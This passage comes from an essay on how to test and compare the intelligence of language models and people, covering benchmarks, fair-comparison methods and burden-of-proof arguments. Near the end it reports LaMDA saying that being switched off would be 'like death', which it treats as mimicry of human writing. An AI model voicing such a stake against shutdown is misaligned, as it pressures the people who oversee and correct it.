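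But the lens can detect only concepts that a single token can name. A concept such as "prompt injection" (text that tries to trick a model into following someone else's instructions) shows up as two separate words. The lens also gives only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear without showing how they are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. If a model also reasons with shapes or quantities that have no name, the lens would miss that reasoning.

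## Whether wordless intelligence can be tested in a language model

Suppose a language model lacks some part of intelligence that nobody can put into words. A written test might not reveal this, because the test consists of words too. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, works through this problem for models trained on text alone:

1. A text-only model receives text and produces text, so any test of it must consist of written questions and written answers.
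2. To measure an ability in this way, researchers must be able to express it in words somehow, for example as a set of questions with right answers.
3. If they can do that, a model could in principle learn from text alone to give the right answers, though perhaps not in the way people do. It might even have memorised them, like Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies.
4. So if nobody can express an ability in words, no test of this kind can show whether a model has it.

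The second step needs care because people can often write down the results of an ability they can't describe, such as judging grammar or spotting a good chess move. Written tests can therefore measure many such abilities. The argument applies only to abilities that don't affect any answer a person could write.

Trott also looks for written questions that nobody could answer without experience of the physical world. Readers of "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke" take "it" to mean the vase, and he used to assume they relied on experience of rocks and vases. But some models trained only to predict text respond much as people do. He now sees no reason in principle why a model couldn't learn from text some way to answer a written question.

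### Two conclusions from one argument

Trott concludes only that claims about inexpressible abilities are "practically impossible to assess" in a text-only model, and he still recommends testing models as hard as possible. Others draw stronger, opposing conclusions from the same reasoning.

One position is that text tests can never show that a model is intelligent, because even a model that does well may lack any ability the tests couldn't reach. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, a post by a robotics laboratory at Brown University, takes a similar position. It describes language models as sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects the idea that conversation without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence.

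One could instead conclude that a missing ability is irrelevant to the argument if no test could reveal it. A critic might say that a model has no real grasp of friendship, but that this will never affect its advice, its stories or anything else it does. The critic then can't use the missing grasp to explain the model's mistakes or predict new ones. Someone could make the same accusation against any person with just as little evidence.

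These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because an ability that can't be tested in writing may still be testable in other ways. A written exam can't show whether someone can balance on a bicycle, but watching them ride can. So critics who say that models lack a wordless ability need to say where the lack would show. If it would show in text, they can write a test for it. If it would show in physical work or driving, text tests can't show that the model has the ability, but other tests might. If it wouldn't show anywhere, it is irrelevant to what models can do.

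The difficulty of putting some things into words could still matter to an argument about what models feel. Trott gives pain as one example, which the writer Elaine Scarry said destroys language and reduces people to cries. Doctors have made some progress with a questionnaire on which patients choose words such as "throbbing" or "burning", since certain groups of words help indicate the cause. But a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can still diagnose one. A model may likewise have no experience of pain, but that alone wouldn't make it worse at reasoning about pain.

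### Smells in English and smells in Umpila

A claim that something can't be put into words should be checked in more than one language. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish weak ineffability, in which one language can't express something that another can, from strong ineffability, in which no language can. Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue. A speaker might say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the listener might think this describes its texture. Blue is only weakly ineffable, because English has a word for it.

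Faces are a better candidate for strong ineffability. Most people have struggled to describe someone well enough for a friend to find them at a station. Levinson and Majid consider two kinds of explanation. The part of the mind that recognises faces might pass on only the person's identity, and not the details used to recognise them. Alternatively, people might be aware of the details but lack the language for them, since recognising a face depends on the exact positions of many features and ordinary words are bad at describing exact proportions. The first explanation predicts that even people who draw well would be as bad at drawing a face from memory as they are at describing it.

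Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that anything can in principle be put into words, because people can always add words to a language. That may be true, but speakers have to agree on what a new word refers to, which is easier for a colour that everyone can see than for a private sensation.

In *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) studied how much languages differ by asking 313 speakers of 20 languages, three of them sign languages, to name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. They measured agreement among speakers of the same language as D = Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1), where N is the number of descriptions and nᵢ is the number of people who gave description i. D is the chance that two speakers picked at random gave the same description. If eight of ten people call something red and two call it pink,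 D is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or 0.64.

The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while the reverse was true for speakers of Umpila, an Australian language. Smell came last in most of the overall comparisons, but Majid and colleagues also cite earlier work with the Jahai, hunter-gatherers of the Malay Peninsula, who describe smells as easily as things they see.

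English speakers' trouble with smells is therefore poor evidence that smells can't be described in words. Disagreement between speakers is also an imperfect measure of what people can't say, because two speakers might choose different words that both work. What a model can learn about something from text depends on how well the languages in its training text describe it. A model trained mostly on English might learn little about smells, even though it could have learned more from another language.

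### Counting mugs without steam

Many current models take images as well as text, which removes much of the difficulty that Trott describes. The question and answer can still be in words, while getting from one to the other takes an ability that nobody can explain. For example, a person can say how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them without being able to explain how she recognizes steam.

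That task comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that people without special knowledge find easy. Each question had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the questions include an image.

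The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a family as solved only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Mistakes in visual perception, commonly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 58% of the questions include images, so the number of image questions alone doesn't explain that share. Extra reasoning also helped much less with image questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the picture and reasoned from the mistake.

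These failures fit the claim by Browning and LeCun that text leaves out much of what people see. But the models had trained on images too, so gaps in text can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also selected questions that models had already got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

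### Judgements at a glance

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested judgements that people make quickly and may find hard to justify. The tasks include judging whether a car would fit between two parked cars and explaining why someone in a silent video stops running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the 522 tasks correctly, while the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly.

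The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the images or videos, and its score fell to 6.6%. The wording revealed little about the answers, so the model would have needed information from the images or videos to score well. People were unsure of their answers to 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of them right, so they could use visual knowledge they didn't fully trust.

Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception, 41% to mistakes about things the picture implied but didn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic. More reasoning sometimes led to worse results. When they raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort by one setting, its score for working out what had happened before a scene fell by 14 points. Software that let models zoom in and re-examine images helped them find details they had missed but hardly reduced their mistakes about depth.

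People scored far higher than the models, but the selection of tasks favoured people. Reviewers rejected about 85% of the proposed tasks and kept only those whose answers they all agreed on, which almost guaranteed a high human score.

People make mistakes on tests of this kind too, and models sometimes do better. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about a scene after something in it has moved. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. On one type of question about depth, every human error was the answer that would have been right before the movement. The best models judged distances in exact units better than people did. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that visual intelligence is several abilities and that models lack only some of them.

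### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles without words. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out the rule behind some coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the latest competition with a system that solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

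ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the newest model, from Faisal.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, carrying forward only the notes it chose to write | 62.7% |
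| GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its hidden reasoning | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with its developer's memory features | 100% |

When GPT-6 Astra kept its hidden reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize got those medians by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. GPT-6 Astra had no instructions, and it used too few actions to have won by trying everything.

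The model did turn the games into symbols. Its notes included lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving coloured parts in a certain order. This worked because the games, though wordless, use grids of coloured squares that anyone can write out as tables of numbers without losing anything. Success at the games shows that a model can match people at something people do without words, but not that it can handle what no notation captures. The photographs of mugs and parked cars may be closer to that.

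Poor note-taking may be enough to explain GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9%, without assuming that the model knew more than it could write down. ARC Prize couldn't see the hidden reasoning, which may itself have been largely text.

Robots provide a more direct test of physical skill, since a cup either stays in the gripper or falls. V-JEPA 2 learnt about robot actions after watching over a million hours of video, which shows that a network can learn something about movement without a written description. Because it learnt from video, its success is little evidence of what a language model could do with the same arm. Researchers would also need a person to operate that arm by remote control for comparison, because a clumsy gripper could make any controller look incompetent.

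### Wordless insight and new theorems

Most of the mathematicians Hadamard questioned said they thought in vague images. Models trained largely on text now prove important new theorems, which they should be unable to do if such images were essential to mathematical ability and text couldn't convey them. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics line by line. The hypothesis has major consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

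Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how its author found it. A system can therefore have the ability to prove hard new theorems without a human mathematician's experience of images, and training largely on text can do much to produce that ability. Anyone who still thinks that models lack mathematical insight has to explain what insight contributes besides finding proofs. One possible answer is that mathematicians use it to judge which problems are worth attempting. These results don't test that kind of judgment, because people had chosen both problems long beforehand.

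The results also don't show how the models found their proofs. Written proofs may contain enough traces of their authors' insight for a model to learn from. A model may instead replace insight with long symbolic working, much as GPT-6 Astra did in the games. Or it may have developed something like Hadamard's images, perhaps partly from the pictures that many models now train on.

Researchers could look for such images inside a model. The method that Gurnee and colleagues used at Anthropic finds only patterns linked to words, so it would miss an idea with no name. But researchers could suppress those patterns while the model searched for a proof. If the model still found the key idea, the idea probably didn't depend on them. If the model failed, researchers would learn much less, because it also needs those patterns for ordinary multi-step reasoning.

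## What successes and failures show when people and models are compared

A model's success or failure on a test may not show whether it has the ability the test measures, and the same is true of people. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky gave linguists the terms competence, for an underlying ability, and performance, for what someone does on a particular occasion.

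An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". She may get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit squeaked", which follows the rules of grammar but overloads her memory. But if she can't understand a sentence in Mandarin, it is because she doesn't know the language.

Psychologists who study babies and animals often have to tell these two kinds of failure apart. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example of each. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead.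 He learnt some signs but never the grammar, so the fairer test confirmed that he lacked the ability.

### Three ways to make a comparison fairer

Firestone proposes treating machines with the same care, and takes most of his examples from the image-recognition networks of the 2010s.

One proposal is to give the machine human limits before comparing it with people. A network receives every pixel of an image exactly, while the human eye blurs fine detail. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network labels it a dog. Some researchers concluded from this that networks process images in a completely different way from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly took them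 for dogs.

Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. The label is less absurd than it seems, because the network had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't answer "some bars". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

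The third proposal is to test people and models with different materials when the same ones would favour one of them. Psychologists already reward rats with water and adults with money. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising a small patch of a photograph collapsed when the patch shrank below a certain size, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. But the researchers had used people's responses to choose the patches. When Funke and colleagues used patches chosen with a network, the network's accuracy collapsed too.

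Some differences between people and models remain after accounting for all this. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. People learned one such problem from six examples, but the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. Blurred vision, a restricted choice of answers and unsuitable pictures can't explain this result, so Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep.

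### Hidden abilities and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under fair testing conditions", a definition that doesn't presuppose a humanlike mind. They also describe two errors that lead people to underrate models.

They call one of these errors auxiliary oversight. It consists of overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability. They discuss three such reasons:

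- **The test demands something extra.** If ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a program.
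- **The model has too little computation.** Someone used glow sticks to make lamps in jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers at first preferred "jars" as the missing word. With more repetitions it switched to "glow sticks".
- **Another process interferes.** A small network can learn a general method for a type of arithmetic and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier in training get in the way.

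The last of these is the most debatable, since the network's ability could simply be called fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method inside the network. That shows the method exists, but anyone who relied on the network would still get wrong answers.

The other error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from people. A model that has learnt a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. In an earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast such a model with one that has memorised a table of sums and can't add anything outside it. So the mechanism still matters, because it determines whether the model will succeed in new cases.

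Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they don't think every feature of those abilities should become a requirement. This answers a possible objection that people are the natural standard because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

### Eighty sentences and two ways to mark them

A dispute about grammar shows how much can depend on the choice of test. The dispute is now dated, since it concerns models from 2022 and 2023, but it bears on the claim by Mahowald and colleagues that language models have formal competence.

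In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences covering eight points of grammar, half of them grammatical. For each sentence, they asked every model ten times, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
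| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% |

A model that always said yes would have scored 50%. The figures for davinci3 imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but also more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent, giving their less common answer to a sentence about twice in ten tries on average.

The researchers put the same question to 80 native speakers. Each speaker judged the ten sentences for one point of grammar, again ten times per sentence. People did much better than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and became more accurate and consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learnt the relevant rules.

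Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests its understanding of the term "grammatically correct". Many people speak a language well without being able to discuss its grammar. They therefore paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

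By this measure the models were perfect or nearly perfect on every point except clauses nested inside one another, where people had also done badly, with 47.1% correct. The models' probabilities also helped to predict people's answers. A sentence's surprisal measures how improbable it is, and is the sum of −log p(word | earlier words) over all its words. The lower a sentence's surprisal was compared with its twin's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

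Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had been told to press one of two keys, while the models could answer in any form. When they reran the test giving the models the instructions people had seen, the two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Some of the human "mistakes" may also have been differences in usage. 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

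Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that more than half of the sentences in the new test were not in the original one, and that choosing between two sentences is different from judging one. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

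The cut-off is a poor test, because surprisal also rises with length. Suppose each word in a grammatical sentence has a probability of one in eight, which is a surprisal of 3 bits. A 20-word sentence then has a surprisal of 60 bits, and a five-word sentence has 15. If a grammatical error lowered the probability of one word in the five-word sentence to one in 1,024, the total would rise only to 22 bits. Any cut-off that accepts the long correct sentence will also accept the short incorrect one. Comparing twins avoids this problem.

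But Leivada and colleagues are right that the people never got to choose between two matched sentences, which is an easier task. The probabilities show that the models had learnt a good deal of grammar, but not that they could use it to judge a sentence on request. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the results of asking models for such judgements as mixed, and warns that the method may underestimate what they know about syntax.

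In the data from the rerun, Leivada and colleagues also found that a model that should have replied "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct answer, though nobody would give a person credit for it. One example doesn't show how many such replies there were or how much they raised the models' scores.

### Practice that only people received

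Millière and Rathkopf recount another dispute about older models, this one over nested clauses. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on matching a verb to a distant subject, and people did better. For instance, in a sentence that begins "The keys that the man who the girls like holds", the next verb should be "are", to agree with "keys".

Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the test sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had attempted.

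A few examples are probably too few to teach English agreement from scratch, so they more likely made the task clear to the models than taught them something new. The objection that the examples taught the models would also apply to the people, who had many more of them. The untrained people in the study by Dentella and colleagues did badly with nested clauses, which suggests that people may need practice too.

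This remedy can also bias the comparison in the model's favour, for example if a researcher rewrites the prompt 50 times and reports the best result, but tests each person only once.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that the horse knew when to stop by watching the questioner, who tensed and relaxed without meaning to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cites the case as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it.

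Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes the problems in more detail. The test questions may have been in a model's training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A network may also rely on an accidental clue. For example, one that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to rulers.

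Exams designed for people also rely on two assumptions that, as Mitchell points out, aren't safe for models. The first is that related skills tend to go together. A person who passes the bar exam can probably handle many legal tasks that weren't on it, but a model may excel at one task and fail at a similar one. The second is that no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet.

Researchers can look for memorised methods by altering familiar problems. Researchers at Apple did this by adding irrelevant details to school mathematics questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. According to The Yale Review, all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered questions than on the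 originals.

This suggests those models were partly following the usual pattern of textbook questions, in which every number is used. Schoolchildren learn that pattern too, so a comparison would have to test people with the same distracting details.

Current models are much more reliable, but not perfectly reliable. The best ones answered nearly every question in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, but their average score fell by about 11 points when they had to be consistently right. The stricter marking explains much of this drop. A solver who gets 97% of questions right and makes mistakes at random will get all four questions in a family right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is therefore good evidence that models are sometimes unreliable, but weak evidence that they had memorised the answers.

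People are less reliable than test designers often assume. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests of common sense and social understanding. On average, their answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

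A model with a perfect score on that test would answer very differently from most people, and a model's answers might match theirs when they are marked wrong. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from humanlike performance, which includes similar mistakes and doubts. Only human-level performance matters for a mathematical proof, but there may be no better standard than people's opinions for judging whether a joke is funny.

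### The cameraman and the director

A model can also give the right answer by a method unlike the brain's. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. These included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which use the same words but mean different things.

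The researchers calculated how similar people's brain activity was for the two sentences in each pair, and how similar the sentences were according to several computer models. They then measured how well each model's similarities matched those from the brain. Across all pairs, every type of model matched the brain data to some extent. The table gives the results in the brain's language network for the 918 pairs that shared many words.

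| Measure of similarity | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Language models (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Diagram of how the parts of the sentence are related | 0.047 |
| Separate word meanings for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 |
| People's own ratings | Close to 0 |

The language models treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the claim that such models represent sentence meaning as the brain does.

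Language models' overall activity matched the brain data poorly, but this doesn't show that the models can't tell who brought what to whom. People's own ratings of the sentences also failed to match the brain data, even though people understand the sentences. The method with the highest correlation used GPT-4 to label each word's role, so a language model could evidently identify the roles well enough to help produce the best match.

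In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied four small or older models trained only to predict words. Although "the lawyer saved the author" means the same as "the author was saved by the lawyer", the models' overall activity for it was more like their activity for "the author saved the lawyer". But some of the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, reliably tracked who did what to whom. The models had this information, but it had little influence on their overall activity.

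An unfamiliar mechanism is evidence against an ability if it would lead to failures. The network that relied on rulers would probably misjudge a malignant lesion photographed without one. To draw a similar conclusion from the brain scans, researchers would have to show that models confuse the cameraman with the director when asked what happened.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

- People and models should get equivalent instructions, examples and practice, as they did once Lampinen had added examples to the prompts.
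- Researchers should measure the same thing on both sides. Choosing the better of two sentences is not the same task as judging one.
- The test should not depend on an unrelated skill, such as counting along a shuffled alphabet, unless researchers test that skill separately.
- Researchers should test real people instead of assuming that they would all give the official answer, which they often didn't in the study by Ying and colleagues.
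- Some questions should be new or altered, like the one about Oliver's kiwis, so that a memorised method gives the wrong answer.
- Researchers who examine the mechanism should ask whether it will work in new cases. Reliance on a ruler fails this test, but a poor match with brain scans doesn't.
- If a difference remains after all this, as it did when nine networks tried to tell whether two shapes were the same, researchers should accept it as evidence of a missing ability.

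## Who has to prove what

Even a fair comparison may not settle whether a model has an ability. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding which side loses when the evidence isn't enough. In a criminal trial, for instance, the defendant is acquitted unless the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. People who argue about whether language models think have no agreed rule, and the rules they appeal to favour different sides.

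### Whoever says that models think must show it

Many sceptics hold that anyone who claims that models think should offer some evidence, and that nobody else has to prove that they don't. They have good reason to be strict, because people see minds too easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around and saw a story of pursuit and fear. One evolutionary explanation is that it was safer to see too many minds than too few, since running from a bush that moved in the wind did little harm, but failing to notice a predator could be fatal.

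Experts may also anthropomorphise language models. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers, using a program that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a term such as "language model". Among papers about language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. But this measures wording, and people can use such wording without meaning it literally, as when a driver says her car "hates the cold". Nor does the tendency to anthropomorphise show that models don't think, since people who see minds too readily will sometimes be right.

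The rule also doesn't settle which claim is surprising. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro argues that the default has shifted. Models now solve new problems, and researchers have found organised representations inside them, so he thinks a flat denial of their intelligence also needs evidence. He calls this his most contested claim, and by intelligence he means only the ability to achieve goals in many situations, including new ones. People can accept the claim and remain undecided about whether models understand or feel anything.

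### Models deserve the inference we make about people

Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge one another. They add, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have provided. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a similar rule, "Ascribe Mentality, Absent Defeaters". A defeater is information that cancels a normal reason for believing something. For example, if a wall looks red, you normally have reason to believe it is red, but you lose that reason if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it.

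This rule is appealing because it guards against prejudice. Gilestro's example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her to find out whether she had written it herself. White poets didn't normally face such an examination. Wheatley passed, but Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced her and "could not produce a poet". He had decided beforehand what an African could be, so no poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the mistake, and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything in a debate about machines.

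Tim Maudlin, who compared models to imitation apples, denies that holding models to a different standard is prejudice. He would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. He is wary of the inference for a model because engineers built it. He thinks a model's origin is what *Deflating Deflationism* calls a defeater. The two sides could therefore accept the rule and still disagree about what a model's origin cancels.

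### The simpler explanation wins

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for research on animals, now known as Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through the railings until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually get faster at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan's canon would also forbid crediting a language model with reasoning when remembered text would explain its answer.

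The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that researchers can also make the opposite mistake, which he called anthropodenial: refusing to see humanlike traits in animals whatever the evidence. He argued that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. If a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight, as a person might, denying that it feels any sympathy gives a simpler account of its mind. But it makes the account of evolution more complicated, because the same behaviour then needs a separate cause in each of two closely related species.

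De Waal's argument doesn't apply to language models because they aren't related to us. They are trained on text we wrote, which could make their behaviour resemble ours even if its causes were quite different.

However, it's often hard to say which explanation of a model's behaviour is simpler. "It only predicts the next word" is short but doesn't explain how the predictions produce a correct proof. Morgan later added that his canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Researchers have such evidence for some models. For example, Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answer by replacing its internal representation of "spider" with one of "ant".

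### Whoever says something is missing must name it

Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving, and to say at what point they would admit that the models are doing more than mimicry. He requires them to name a test that someone can run, and whose result would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. They must choose the test in advance and accept the result.

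He accuses some researchers of breaking the second condition. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, six models agreed with experts' ratings of news sources 85% to 97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. They could reply that the models may have read about the reputations of these news sources. But they would then be claiming that the models lack a specific ability, judging unfamiliar sources, and researchers could test that claim with articles from invented newspapers.

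The legal philosopher Brian Leiter names another possible gap in the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on his blog, Leiter Reports. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons but write only about the law. Models that learn from written judgments never see the other reasons, and Leiter says law professors find that the models decide cases more like students than like judges. A commenter objected that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a brilliant student who had never met a judge would make the same mistakes.

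Some sceptics have nothing to name, because they claim only that the evidence hasn't convinced them. Others may notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, as an experienced nurse may worry about a patient whose readings are all normal. Gilestro allows people to remain undecided on a specific question as long as they say what would change their minds. The nurse may not be able to say that, but her colleagues can check how often the patients she worries about get worse. A sceptic's hunches about models likewise deserve trust if they have a good record of predicting the models' failures.

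### The same words from another cause

The main reason for treating language models differently from people is that developers train them to produce text like ours. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, explains this with the example of the viceroy butterfly, whose wings resemble those of the monarch, which predators avoid because it is toxic. A bird that knew about this resemblance could not conclude from a viceroy's wings that it was toxic. The viceroy might still be toxic, but the bird would need other evidence. Schwitzgebel adds that a model's training likewise only removes a reason for thinking it is conscious, and doesn't show that it isn't.

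The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make a similar argument in an essay carried by YFile (2023), York University's news site. LaMDA, a Google language model, told an engineer that being switched off would be "exactly like death for me". These words would be evidence of fear if they came from a person, but LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including many descriptions of fear and information about which ones people find believable. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, which can arise without any intent to deceive.

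Nonverbal behavior raises the same problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The grimace isn't evidence of pain, because the robot is built to make that expression in response to pressure. By contrast, an octopus that tends a wound or gives up something it values to avoid a severe injury can't have learned from human writing what people take for pain.

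Andrews and Birch's argument is about feelings. It is weaker when applied to intellect, because a system can describe fear without being afraid but can't fake a correct proof. Similarly, Schwitzgebel says AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, isn't a mimic, because its training rewarded it for winning and not for looking like a Go player. He says his argument applies less straightforwardly to language models that developers also reward for correct answers. He still thinks it justifies doubt about their consciousness, since their humanlike manner comes mostly from human text.

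Many tests provide some evidence of reasoning but not proof. A model may have been trained on hundreds of stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, so it may predict where the owner will look without working out what she believes. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) points out that someone can trust such a test for people but not for models without being inconsistent. The remedy is to find cases in which copying and reasoning lead to different answers. Gilestro describes an experiment of this kind in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When their turn came, they rolled the closest ball, whereas mere copying would have led them to roll the more distant one they had seen the other bee move.

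### From 10% to 18% or 77%

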